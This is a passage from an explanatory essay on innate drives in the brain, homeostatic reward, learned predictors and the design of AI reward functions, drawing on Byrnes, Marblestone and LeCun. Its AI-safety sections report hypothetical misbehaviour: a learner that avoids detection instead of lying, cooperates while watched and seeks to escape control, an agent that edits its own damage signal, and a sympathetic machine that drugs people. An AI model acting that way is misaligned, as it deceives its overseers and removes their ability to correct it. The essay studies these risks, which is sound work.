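Each h is the current level of something the body regulates, and each h* is its set point. The example above has a single need and sets both n and m to 1. Keramati and Gutkin argue that n should be larger than m, and both larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, a single need counts as the square of its distance from the set point. The meal is then worth 16 − 1 = 15 at level 6 and 36 − 9 = 27 at level 4, so food is more rewarding to the hungrier animal.

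One need can also reduce the value of satisfying another. If the animal at level 6 is thirsty too, with its water level 6 below its set point, the value of the meal drops from 15 to about 3.4. This agrees with experiments in which one strong need weakens the effect of others, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. An animal that follows the formula also avoids gambles, because under the formula one large deviation is worse than several small ones.

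Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximizes this reward, while discounting later rewards, also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time. The result depends on discounting because, without it, the loss from moving away from a set point cancels the gain from moving back, so only the starting and finishing levels affect the total. An animal that nearly starved and then ate its fill would collect as much reward as one that ate at once.

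The formula also explains behaviour that seems to make matters worse. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature. In one experiment, animals received a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, and over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal learns to do the same, because warming up early reduces the deviation that follows. A simple thermostat would not do this, because the temperature is still normal when the signal arrives.

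In another experiment, thirsty animals could peck a key to get water. They learned to do so when the water came by mouth, but not when the same amount went straight into the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain estimates a drink's effect on the body from taste and other sensations in the mouth, and gives the reward at once rather than waiting to measure that effect. This fits the speed of dopamine responses. It also means the steering subsystem needs its own senses, and Byrnes argues that these include vision and smell as well as taste.

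An estimate can be wrong, as when saccharin tastes as if it contains energy but has none. For very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin suggest adding a bonus, T, that doesn't depend on need. If T is 2, the meal that earned −1 at level 9 now earns +1, and the animal eats past its set point. At level 12 another meal would earn −3 + 2 = −1, so it stops there. An engineer who wrote a drive for a robot would have the same problem whenever the robot's sensors measured something that usually, but not always, accompanied what the engineer wanted.

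The formula is also relevant to the starting problem. A learner needs experience to find out which actions are harmful, but an animal can't survive finding out what a lethal temperature is like. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that knew nothing, began 30 units from its set point and could move one unit at a time in either direction. In a million steps it never went more than 40 units away. An agent moving at random usually turns back before it has gone far, and each time it returns to a level it already knows, it has learned that stepping outward was punishing. This works for dangers that increase gradually, but not for sudden ones such as a hawk.

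Some anatomical evidence supports the theory. One part of the hypothalamus detects hormones that indicate hunger and the body's stores of fat and carbohydrate. Neurons elsewhere in the hypothalamus that release orexin respond to these signals and excite dopamine neurons. Some of the hormones also act directly on dopamine neurons. Leptin, which indicates plentiful fat, inhibits them, and ghrelin, which indicates hunger, excites them.

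*Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) later extended the idea to how the basal ganglia adjust learned values to the body's present needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applied it to salt appetite, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applied it to artificial agents that learn what to eat.

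The formula suits needs that have a set point, such as the need for food. Curiosity has no obvious set point, and neither does a bank balance, so a drive to raise a bank balance never produces the −1 that makes a well-fed animal stop eating.

### The training signals that AI has neglected

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, divides AI research into three parts in an essay for Asterisk. Architectures determine how a system builds complex patterns out of simple ones, learning rules determine how it changes after an error, and training signals determine what counts as an error. He thinks researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have explored training signals far too little.

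He had worked out much of the argument by 2016, with Wayne and Kording. They proposed that the brain trains its different parts on different *cost functions*, which are rules for scoring how badly a part is doing its job, and that these rules change as the animal grows up. A child's visual system might first learn simple contrasts and only later faces. This makes evolutionary sense because genes can specify a rule for learning a skill with much less information than they would need to specify the finished skill. Keeping the scoring rules separate from the learning method also lets evolution improve the method for the whole cortex, or change one area's rule to help with that area's task, without disturbing the other.

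Marblestone and colleagues distinguish their proposal from the idea, close to Hawkins's view, that the cortex runs one algorithm everywhere and its areas differ only in their input. Under their proposal, the areas could share a learning method and still have different jobs, because other circuits score them differently. The cortex's similarity across regions, which Hawkins relies on, fits both views equally well.

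Many of these signals are not drives in the ordinary sense. An error signal that trains one patch of cortex to detect faces need not feel good or bad to the animal, or affect what it decides to do. Marblestone and colleagues leave aside the overall reward that an animal pursues, referring readers to models by O'Reilly and others, and insist that it is only part of the explanation. Their case for richer training signals is therefore broader than Byrnes's case for innate drives, and someone could accept theirs while doubting that a machine needs anything like hunger.

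Marblestone argues that although evolution favours survival and reproduction, an animal couldn't learn from a reward for either, because the signal would come only after it had died or failed to mate. Evolution has instead provided many intermediate rewards, for food and warmth and also for play, exploration and company. These rewards differ between species. A young squirrel is interested in acorns, for example, and a beaver may find picking up sticks rewarding.

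Songbirds show how elaborate a reward can be. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its brain computes a reward, without any food, by comparing each note with the memorised song, and its dopamine neurons respond according to whether the note came out closer to that song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so it performs without correcting itself.

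Marblestone also cites a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A large set of innate rules needs particular neurons to connect to particular others, and having many cell types is a way to arrange that. Patel suggested in the interview, and Marblestone agreed, that this could explain how such a small genome produces such a capable brain, since a reward rule may take only a line of code. The atlas fits Marblestone's theory, but these regions also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, so many of the cell types may have nothing to do with teaching the cortex.

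Marblestone told Patel it was a "personal hunch" that training signals had been neglected. Patel wondered whether the brain's advantage might instead lie in how it represents sights and sounds, and Marblestone replied that the possibilities were hard to separate without much better maps of the brain. He mentioned a project based on neuroscientist Doris Tsao's work, which tries to make vision easier to learn by building assumptions about surfaces into the architecture.

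The history of AI counts somewhat against Marblestone's argument. In 2019 Richard Sutton drew what he called the bitter lesson from decades of research, which is that general methods with a great deal of computing power beat hand-crafted designs. A large collection of hand-written training signals looks like the kind of design that loses. Language models learn most of what they know from a very simple objective, predicting the next word or part of a word. Marblestone told Patel that the reinforcement learning that companies then add is crude even by the standards of ten years earlier, and that it was "kind of crazy" that it worked. Its success suggests that simple signals can teach a model a lot when data are plentiful. Marblestone's argument is strongest for learners that must learn from little data, as children do. He accepts that if large language models turn out to be enough for general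 intelligence, Byrnes's account of the brain will have little to offer AI safety.

### A cost that the agent cannot change

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an agent design that includes innate drives. He set out to explain how machines might learn as efficiently as animals and people do. The agent has a world model, which predicts the results of a given series of actions, and a cost module, which rates how uncomfortable each predicted state would be. The agent looks for the actions with the lowest total discomfort.

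Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the cost module as having two parts. The *intrinsic cost* measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or the violation of a rule its designers built in. It is hard-wired and does not change with training. The *critic* learns from experience to predict future intrinsic cost. In reinforcement learning terms, the intrinsic cost is the reward function with its sign reversed, and the critic estimates value.

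Suppose a robot is carrying a heavy box towards a staircase. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so the intrinsic cost is low. If the robot has fallen downstairs before, its critic predicts a high cost, and the robot looks for another way down. In slides for a talk in April 2022, LeCun noted that every part of the cost module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to its plan would affect the cost. It can then improve the plan step by step without trying alternatives at random.

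LeCun keeps the intrinsic cost fixed because an agent able to change it might drift into bad behaviour or stop behaving usefully. A robot that could retrain its own sense of damage, for example, could lower its discomfort by no longer registering falls. The critic, however, has to be trainable because no designer could list every situation that leads to a fall.

LeCun had earlier argued, with Zador, that AI systems would have no survival instinct because they had not evolved. His proposal is compatible with that argument, because the agent has only the drives that its designers choose. But Meta AI lists damage to the agent as an example of an intrinsic cost, and an agent that plans ahead to avoid damage has something close to a survival instinct, though designers would have built it in to protect expensive robots.

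A fixed module is also limited by what it can detect. Sensors can detect a collision or a low battery, but not a broken promise or hurt feelings. Such things could affect the intrinsic cost only if something connected that cost to concepts the agent learns after its designers have finished. Byrnes thinks the brain solves this problem with Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the innate circuits are about to do.

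## How fixed circuits could steer learned concepts

Genes can connect the receptors for sugar to a circuit that makes sweetness rewarding, because those receptors and their nerves are in the same place in every member of the species. People also lose sleep over debts, but genes cannot connect the concept of debt to a circuit in the same way, because nobody is born with the concept and the cortical neurons that come to represent it differ from one person to the next.

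In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes gives the social example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies she thinks he is stupid. The remark stings, which he attributes to an innate drive to feel liked and admired. But to take offence, he has to understand grammar, politics and what people like Rita tend to mean. His cortex stores all of that as a huge mass of unlabelled patterns, and nothing in the hypothalamus represents Rita. In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone calls this a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how abstract symbols become connected to the things they stand for.

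Byrnes thinks two quick answers are inadequate. The first is that the genome connects the right cortical neurons to the drive, but it would need some way of picking them out. The second is that the brain learns the connection. That may be true, but a learner needs a signal that corrects it when it is wrong, and this answer leaves the source of that signal unexplained. A drive to have many descendants would have had an obvious evolutionary benefit, but *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* notes that the genome can't locate that concept either, and that some people never acquire it.

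### Two sets of senses

Byrnes's own answer starts from the fact that the brain processes much of its sensory input twice. Signals from the eyes go to the visual cortex, which learns, and also to the superior colliculus, where most of the processing is innate. Taste signals go to a region of the cortex and also to a cell group in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. In *The Accidental Mind*, the neuroscientist David Linden presents this duplication as a prime example of clumsy design by evolution, which has no foresight. Byrnes disagrees and says he would put two sensory systems into a machine on purpose.

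His reason is that genes can only wire together circuits they can specify in advance. When a hawk dives at a mouse, the mouse sees a dark blob growing in the upper part of its view. A circuit in its brainstem detects such blobs and connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run. Suppose evolution had used the visual cortex as the detector instead. The cortex learns whatever patterns turn up in its input, and these might not include growing dark blobs. Even if they did, the neurons involved would vary from mouse to mouse, so the genome couldn't specify which ones to connect to the running circuit.

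A detector that works from birth has to be crude. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes describes the brainstem's visual detectors as responding to fairly simple patterns of blobs and moving textures. A circuit for detecting venomous spiders would also respond to centipedes and harmless spiders, and would miss venomous spiders that looked unusual and kept still.

This is a convincing reason for an animal to have both systems, but it doesn't prove that evolution kept both for this reason. Speed might have been reason enough, since the colliculus can start a reaction before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Byrnes thinks some or all of the visual detectors may be in a neighbouring cell group rather than in the colliculus itself. The colliculus also isn't completely fixed. It keeps its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned, and it can realign them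 if an animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that this takes only a few adjustable settings.

### What newborns look at

Human beings seem to be born with a detector for faces. In *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, Morton and Johnson (1991) proposed that newborns have a mechanism, CONSPEC, which contains some information about how a face is arranged and makes them look at anything with that arrangement. The name comes from "conspecific", a member of the same species. A separate mechanism, CONLERN, learns what people look like and doesn't affect where a baby looks until the age of two months. According to *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (2015), later versions of the theory place CONLERN in the cortex and CONSPEC below it, where CONSPEC guides the cortex to the faces it needs to learn from. Byrnes's two subsystems are arranged in much the same way.

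Researchers usually show newborns three dark shapes arranged like two eyes above a mouth, and then the same shapes in another arrangement. In the comparison illustrated in Macmillan's *Newborns' preference for faces*, newborns looked at the face-like pattern for nearly twice as long. Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991), in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, repeated an earlier experiment on which patterns newborns follow with their eyes, then ran it again in a different maternity hospital. In the first hour of life, both the arrangement of the features and some of their details affected what newborns followed. The preference for following faces declined in the second month, about when CONLERN is supposed to take effect.

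Animal studies help answer sceptics' objection that even half an hour of looking at parents and midwives gives a baby time to learn something, because experimenters can control what animals have seen. *Face detection mechanisms* (2024) reports that newly hatched chicks and tortoises also prefer face-like patterns although they have never seen a face, and that one experiment found the preference in human fetuses. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (2011) adds that the preference isn't limited to faces of an animal's own species, which suggests that many vertebrates inherited the same mechanism.

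Researchers still disagree about what the detector responds to. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* (2018) notes that newborns also prefer other top-heavy patterns, such as a triangle standing on its point, and that by three months only the preference for faces remains. Newborns may therefore have no face detector, only a preference for shapes with more in the upper half. By contrast, Slater (2002), in *Visual perception in the newborn infant*, thinks newborns have a representation of the face that is much more detailed than three dots. His evidence includes their preference for attractive faces. Byrnes's theory is compatible with either view, since even a preference for top-heavy shapes would direct a baby's eyes at its parents much of the time.

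The theory requires the detector to be outside the cortex. *Fast Detector/First Responder* (2017) argues that it very likely is, because the cortex is immature at birth and subcortical structures seem to control what newborns do with their eyes. *Face processing in animal models* (2024) mentions patients who can still process faces to some extent after damage to the visual cortex. This evidence is indirect, and Slater says researchers debate how much of newborn vision is subcortical.

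### How a Thought Assessor learns

An innate detector explains why people jump when a spider runs across the floor, but not why they jump when somebody tells them there is a spider behind them. To account for this, Byrnes proposes Thought Assessors, learned predictors that each belong to one steering circuit. He thinks most of them are in the striatum and the amygdala.

In this scheme, genes specify the connection from the Thought Assessor down to its steering circuit and another that carries corrections back up. Learning decides which cortical neurons influence the Thought Assessor. The genome therefore never has to pick out the neurons that represent spiders. For fear, the process would go like this:

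1. A spider runs across the floor. An innate detector fires, and a steering circuit speeds up the heart and makes the person jittery.
2. The steering circuit sends its Thought Assessor a signal of how strong the reaction was. The Thought Assessor also receives input from a great many cortical neurons, whose activity represents what the person is seeing and thinking.
3. The Thought Assessor compares the reaction with what it predicted a fraction of a second earlier. If the reaction was stronger than predicted, the inputs that were active beforehand gain influence. If it was weaker, they lose influence.
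4. Later, the mere thought of a spider activates some of the same cortical neurons. The Thought Assessor fires, and its output can set off the reaction with no spider in sight.

In this simple example with invented numbers, a Thought Assessor predicts jitteriness on a scale from 0 to 1. It has three inputs, for the concepts "spider", "cellar" and "garden", and each starts with a weight of 0. Its prediction is the sum of the active concepts' weights. After each event, each of those weights changes by half the error, which is the actual reaction minus the predicted one.

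| Event | Predicted | Actual | Error | New weight of "spider" | New weight of "cellar" | New weight of "garden" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the cellar | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cellar without a spider | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Spider in the garden | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Now a friend tells the person there is a spider on their back. Only "spider" is active, so the Thought Assessor predicts 0.75 and the person gets three quarters of the full reaction, even though no innate detector has fired. The cellar still makes them slightly nervous, and more visits without spiders would reduce the nervousness.

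The update resembles the one that uses the reward prediction error, but here the target is a single bodily reaction. Learning is faster because the signal from the steering circuit gives the correct output directly. A reward measures only how well the learner did, so the learner has to find a better output by trial and error.

It is not obvious how the cellar could ever produce the actual reaction of 0 in the table's second row, because a Thought Assessor that predicts jitteriness can itself make the person jittery. Byrnes suggests that a steering circuit usually follows the prediction. While it does, the signal it sends back copies the prediction, so there is no error. The Thought Assessor learns only when its prediction changes or when the steering circuit overrides that prediction.

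Byrnes illustrates an override with a story from the psychiatrist David Burns's schooldays. Burns wanted to join a stage crew but was afraid of heights, so a teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder and wait. He was terrified for about 15 minutes. Then the fear suddenly vanished, and afterwards he loved climbing ladders. In Byrnes's interpretation, some brainstem circuit cancelled the alarm because nothing had happened for so long, and this taught the Thought Assessors that heights were safe. Byrnes admits the account feels like one speculation on top of another.

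Another difficulty is that people are often thinking about something else when a spider appears. If someone was daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the neurons representing her would be active beforehand, and she would become frightening. Byrnes proposes that the innate detector also forces the person's attention onto the spider, so that the cortex is representing the spider when the correction arrives. He adds that the Thought Assessor probably doesn't learn while attention is on something imagined or remembered. He is less sure of this part of the theory than of the innate detectors and predictors, and doesn't know in detail which chemical signals would be responsible.

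Byrnes applies the idea to imprinting. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a visible object, nearly always its mother but sometimes a boot or a box, and then follows it around. Byrnes suggests that the bird's counterpart of the superior colliculus detects anything roughly mother-like and uses that signal to train a Thought Assessor to recognise that object's particular appearance. This training would stop permanently when the critical period ends, so the gosling would keep recognising the same object. Another circuit could then make it rewarding to be near whatever activates that Thought Assessor. Byrnes finds this plausible but says he hasn't read deeply enough about imprinting to know whether it is right.

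### From a prediction to a reward

In Byrnes's theory, the steering subsystem calculates reward from the Thought Assessors' predictions, its own senses and the state of the body, since predictions alone don't make anyone want anything.

Suppose someone who feels sick is about to phone a bakery to order a cake for next week. One Thought Assessor weakly predicts that this plan will lead to eating. The steering subsystem combines that prediction with the present nausea and makes the plan unpleasant to think about. Another Thought Assessor predicts how good the plan is overall, which Byrnes calls valence, and its prediction may be favourable enough for the person to order the cake anyway. The hypothalamus does not need to represent bakeries or next week for any of this to happen.

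Byrnes sketches a similar account of young children's fear of strangers. He supposes that innate detectors respond to the sight, sound and smell of an adult, and that the default reaction is fear unless the Thought Assessors predict comfort or safety. At a first meeting they make no such prediction, so the child is frightened. If the adult stays for a while and plays, and nothing bad happens, the steering subsystem cancels the fear and the Thought Assessors learn from the cancellation. On a later visit they predict a good time, and the child relaxes. The innate part of the circuit only has to detect adults roughly, because the child learns which ones are safe.

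A concept such as debt would take more steps because the brain has no innate detector for it. Perhaps people learn that unpaid bills lead to angry letters and disapproving relatives, innate circuits react to the anger and disapproval, and the Thought Assessors learn to predict those reactions from the thought of the bill. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has traced such a chain through the brain for any concept this abstract. Byrnes acknowledges this kind of gap, saying that he is sometimes moved to do a silly dance in front of a full-length mirror and that science does not yet know which innate circuits are behind it.

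### Birds, flies and a computer program

Songbirds are the clearest case of a brain calculating reward from something it has learned. In a 2016 experiment that Byrnes cites, Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in singing zebra finches while distorting some of the syllables the birds heard themselves sing. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more when an often-distorted syllable was left undistorted. According to Byrnes, these signals go specifically to the part of the brain that controls singing, so the bird appears to have a reward for song separate from its general reward for doing well.

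Marblestone thinks the songbird brain first trains something like a Thought Assessor to judge how well a note matches the adult's song, and then uses its output to train the singing. The experiment establishes that the reward signal exists, but not that this explanation of it is right. Byrnes says he isn't sure whether anyone knows how the bird judges its own notes.

Researchers have a complete map of the connections in a fruit fly's brain, which provides a different kind of evidence. Marblestone reports that the fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different combinations of the fly's internal state and outside cues. Each kind sends signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's learning centre. A set of predictors would need this kind of wiring if each learned from its own correction signal. Smell signals also go to both the mushroom body and an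 area that handles innate responses, as one would expect from Byrnes's argument about the two sensory systems.

The fly also supports the claim that genes leave some connections unspecified. The mushroom body mixes its inputs through a large layer of small cells, and the connections to these cells differ between genetically identical flies. If the pattern is partly random, cells further along can't use it without learning. However, flies are very different from people, and the map shows where the dopamine signals go, but not whether they teach the fly anything like a concept.

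The evidence in mammals is thinner. Byrnes cites 2023 work by Lischinsky and colleagues, who found that two groups of amygdala neurons with different embryonic origins became active in different circumstances and connected to different targets. That fits a theory in which genes lay down many separate channels, but Byrnes acknowledges that he has no very solid evidence either way. The number of Thought Assessors is also unclear. Byrnes speaks of dozens to hundreds, while Marblestone, describing the same theory, suggests hundreds to thousands.

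Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman's 2012 model of hand recognition supports one part of the theory, because its built-in motion cue gives a learned concept a stable label. In his essay, Marblestone suggests a possible next stage, after the model has learned to judge where a person is looking. A baby that can follow its caretaker's gaze can attend to the same things, which helps it imitate people and work out what they are thinking.

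Byrnes's theory also requires the learned concept to trigger an innate reaction in turn. Ullman's program lacks this link, since it recognises hands but has no reactions to them, such as liking or fear.

### Does the cortex start out empty?

The problem depends on Byrnes's claim that the cortex, striatum and most of the amygdala learn from scratch, which many researchers reject. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think that the mind contains specialised modules that evolved for particular tasks. If they are right, part of the problem disappears, because genes that built a module for, say, detecting cheats could also connect it to anger. Joshua Tenenbaum, who models human thought as a kind of probabilistic computer program, would probably disagree with Byrnes too. Other researchers compare the cortex to a neural network that evolution has already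 trained.

Anthony Zador, who argued alongside LeCun that AI would have no survival instinct, has also criticised the emphasis on learning, in a 2019 paper on what artificial networks could take from animal brains. Byrnes objects that the paper considers innateness in the brain as a whole. An animal that can do something at birth may be using its brainstem, so its ability is little evidence about the cortex. As evidence, Byrnes cites 1982 experiments in which infant rats suckled normally after surgeons had removed their cortex.

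A reader with a background in neuroscience raised a more specific objection in the comments on Byrnes's series. When experimenters closed the eyelids of young animals so that they never saw anything, neurons in the visual cortex still responded selectively to lines at particular angles. The cortex also contains orderly maps that look alike in distantly related species. Edges have existed for as long as eyes have, the reader argued, so it would be strange if evolution had not given the cortex a head start with them. Byrnes mentions a possible reply elsewhere: spontaneous waves of activity in the retina may train the cortex before the eyes open.

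Byrnes also argues that a modest head start would hardly matter, because nearly everything in an adult's cortex would still come from learning and the genome would still have no reliable way to locate what was learned. This reply works well for debt and colleagues, but less well for faces, voices or cheating, which people have dealt with for long enough that evolution could have prepared the cortex for them.

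The amygdala may be a harder case for Byrnes's division of the brain. Cory Root, Richard Axel and colleagues reported in 2014 that mice need a fixed pathway from the olfactory bulb to the cortical amygdala for their innate reactions to certain smells. When the experimenters used light to reactivate the amygdala neurons that had responded to such a smell, the mice behaved as if they had smelled it. Part of the amygdala therefore appears to be involved in innate behaviour, where Byrnes would expect learning. He allows for minor exceptions, and a smell pathway could be one. If many parts of the amygdala turned out to work like this, "Thought Assessors" would be a poor description of it.

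Byrnes says his confidence in learning from scratch comes mostly from how well it has worked as an assumption. It rules out so many explanations that he would have expected to get stuck quickly if it were false, but he keeps finding explanations he likes. This is a reason to take the idea seriously, though a theory with hundreds of adjustable predictors can fit a lot of facts. Byrnes does accept that if nobody could find a mechanism linking learned concepts to social instincts, one possible conclusion would be that learning from scratch is wrong.

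Experiments on animals could test the theory more strictly. In mice, an experimenter could find the connection that carries corrections from the freezing circuit to its supposed Thought Assessor, and block it while repeatedly playing a sound just before a mild shock. If Byrnes is right, the mouse will still freeze at the shock but will not learn to freeze at the sound. A second experiment could artificially stimulate the same connection whenever a harmless sound plays. That sound alone should later make the mouse freeze, without making it salivate or do anything else controlled by another circuit. Normal learning in the first experiment would count heavily against the theory, as would a general change in behaviour in the second.

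For social instincts, Byrnes suggests starting with an innate detector, such as the one for faces, and tracing its connections. He expects one of its targets to be a group of cells, probably in the hypothalamus, that is active whenever an animal sees, hears or thinks about another of its kind. Marblestone warns that without better maps of the brain such searches would be "something of a fishing expedition". He thinks the work would need very large mapping projects and new research groups, and would probably still take more than a few years.

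## The case for building in human social drives

Byrnes expects a capable machine to have no conscience by default, so he wants to find out which parts of the human reward function make people care about one another, and whether engineers could build something similar. This reason for studying human drives has little to do with a machine's ability.

### Where moral reasons run out

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes moral reasoning as a process in which people try out various thoughts, notice which ones feel right, and endorse principles accordingly. Suppose a woman gives up her Saturday to help a neighbour with a bad back move house. Asked why, she can say that the neighbour would have been in pain. Asked why that matters, she might appeal to a principle, such as that people should prevent suffering when they easily can. Eventually she will have no further reason to give, except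 that suffering seems bad.

This shows only that chains of reasons end somewhere. Byrnes also claims that they end mostly in innate drives, because the brain unlearns any desire that stops predicting reward. On this view, a lasting desire for justice needs continued support from the reward function.

Some evidence suggests that subcortical circuits produce social feelings. Chen and Macosko cite case studies of people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity during stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus. Marblestone's essay for Asterisk describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and make mice more sociable when they are reunited. These findings make it plausible that human concern for others has innate roots. But Byrnes's argument depends on the claim that every moral conviction would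 fade without a reward to sustain it, which the findings don't show.

### Control the goals or copy the drives

*Two paths forward*, part of a series by Byrnes and last revised in January 2026, contrasts two designs for a brain-like machine. In the "controlled" design, engineers choose a goal for the machine, such as doing whatever its user asks, and build it to pursue that goal. In the "social-instinct" design, they install an edited version of the innate drives behind human sympathy and conscience. They don't choose the machine's particular goals, but they trust it because they understand the process that produced those goals.

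The controlled design needs a reliable way to give a learner a chosen goal. The obvious tool, the reward function, can respond only to what it detects. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) gives the example of a penalty for lying, which in practice is a penalty for getting caught lying, because nobody can punish a lie that nobody has noticed. Byrnes expects a capable learner to end up avoiding detection rather than lies. It would then cooperate while people were watching and look for a chance to escape their control.

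In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world, and he says that almost every published one is. A controlled design could instead reward or penalise what the machine was thinking, if engineers could read a network's internal activity well enough. He believes human social drives already do a crude version of this, because Thought Assessors respond to thoughts as well as actions.

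An advantage of the social-instinct design is that people, who have these instincts, sometimes behave well, whereas there is no natural example of a controlled general intelligence. But nobody yet understands the relevant circuits in detail. Byrnes suggests that researchers might realistically hope to work out the 20 percent of circuits that account for 80 percent of human social behaviour. The remaining behaviour could easily include something important, such as restraint in the use of power.

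The machine would also be unlike any human, perhaps with ten times as many simulated neurons and no human body or childhood. If it were within the human range in every respect, people could predict its behaviour from their own. Since it won't be, its designers would need a theory of how innate drives and experience together produce moral intuitions, and Byrnes says the textbook on that subject hasn't been written. He doesn't expect greater intelligence to make the machine more moral. Of two brilliant scientists, he regards the mathematician Emmy Noether as a very good person and the physicist William Shockley as a very bad one.

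Byrnes argues against the hope that a loving upbringing could replace the innate drives. He says that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees lovingly from birth, and that the stories often end in terrible injuries. He quotes the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a child's tendency to become kind when its parents are kind is itself a product of evolution. A machine without that tendency would learn that the people raising it were kind, but would not become kind itself.

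Byrnes thinks experience matters, since people from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life. But raising a machine at human speed could be impractical. If it could think 1,000 times faster than a person, it could get 20 years of experience in about a week, so thousands of hours of live conversation would take up most of its training time. A company that insisted on such conversation would fall behind its competitors. Byrnes speculates that the machine could instead watch sped-up videos with labels indicating which characters to admire.

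He recommends working on both designs, which can overlap. Engineers might give a controlled machine some social instincts as a safeguard against unforeseen behaviour, or use methods from the controlled design to find faults in a machine with social instincts.

### One circuit with four effects

Byrnes's proposal for how human social drives work centres on a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He introduced it in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (last updated May 2026), and he thinks it underlies compassion, spite and much of people's concern for status and social norms. The circuit becomes active when one person thinks about another. Its effect depends on whether the first sees the second as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the second is thinking about the first. Byrnes names the four resulting kinds of reward as follows.

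| | The other person's thoughts are elsewhere | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

The strength of the reward also depends on how important the other person seems, which the brain judges from the body's arousal at seeing or thinking about them. A simplified formula for the left-hand column would be:

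reward = importance × friendliness × how the person seems to feel

If a friend with an importance of 0.8 and a friendliness of +1 seems miserable, at −5, the reward is 0.8 × 1 × (−5) = −4, so the friend's misery is unpleasant. After a bitter quarrel, friendliness might drop to −1, and the same misery would give a reward of +4. An unimportant stranger would have little effect on the reward in either direction.

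Byrnes suspects that "friend" and "enemy" are two groups of cells that inhibit each other, as the cells for hunger and fullness do. If so, switching from one to the other would change the kind of behaviour as well as the sign of the reward. He acknowledges that nobody has found these cells, so the table is a hypothesis about how to sort familiar behaviour.

### Sympathy Reward

Sympathy Reward makes people feel good when a friend or someone they admire seems happy, and bad when that person seems to be suffering. Believing or imagining that the person is suffering has a similar effect, even if they are far away. The drive trains people to relieve suffering, and Byrnes thinks it is one of the main reasons that general principles such as "prevent suffering" appeal to them.

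Byrnes uses a thought experiment to show how far this concern can reach. Pressing a button would destroy a distant planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea, and nobody would ever know. He would refuse to press it, because the thought of the aliens' fate would be as unpleasant as stubbing his toe. A behaviorist reward function would give a machine no such reason to refuse, because it would not penalize undetected harm.

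Byrnes again argues that a Thought Assessor doesn't learn from what is merely imagined. In his theory, the one that recognises thoughts about people updates only when innate detectors register a face, a voice or a touch. This would explain how compassion for absent people can last, even though a brain that keeps learning might be expected to learn to ignore distant suffering that never has consequences for the person thinking about it. He calls this part of the story oversimplified, but it gives engineers a fairly specific mechanism to try.

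The same drive can also make people callous. If a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, helping is one way to stop the unpleasantness, but looking away is often easier. People can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant, is really doing fine, or isn't quite a person, perhaps by attending to a deformity instead of a face. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend. His possible explanations include love, anxiety that holds the attention, and the pleasure of imagining how compassionate one looks.

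Sympathy can go wrong even when people act on it. They may help one person in ways that hurt another, give in to someone who exaggerates distress, or worry about the welfare of a teddy bear. Sympathy also gives people some motive to make others happy against their will, for instance by slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes also cites the historical use of lobotomies. In 2026 he suggested that a powerful machine with sympathy alone might strap everyone down and keep them on heroin.

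A reader commenting on *Social drives 1* challenged the division between friends and enemies, citing a survey in Afghanistan in which 65 percent of respondents said they would save the life of a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them, and 31 percent said they wouldn't. Schadenfreude would seem to lead to the opposite result. But respondents reported only what they would do, and someone might spare an enemy out of religious duty or concern for their reputation while feeling no sympathy. The survey is evidence against any simple rule that people enjoy their enemies' suffering, but it doesn't show which drive was responsible for the answers.

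### Approval Reward

Approval Reward makes people feel good when friends and people they admire seem to approve of them or what they are doing, and bad when those people seem to disapprove. According to *Social drives 2* (2025), it trains people to be helpful, seek prestige, and follow the norms of those they look up to. For example, 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

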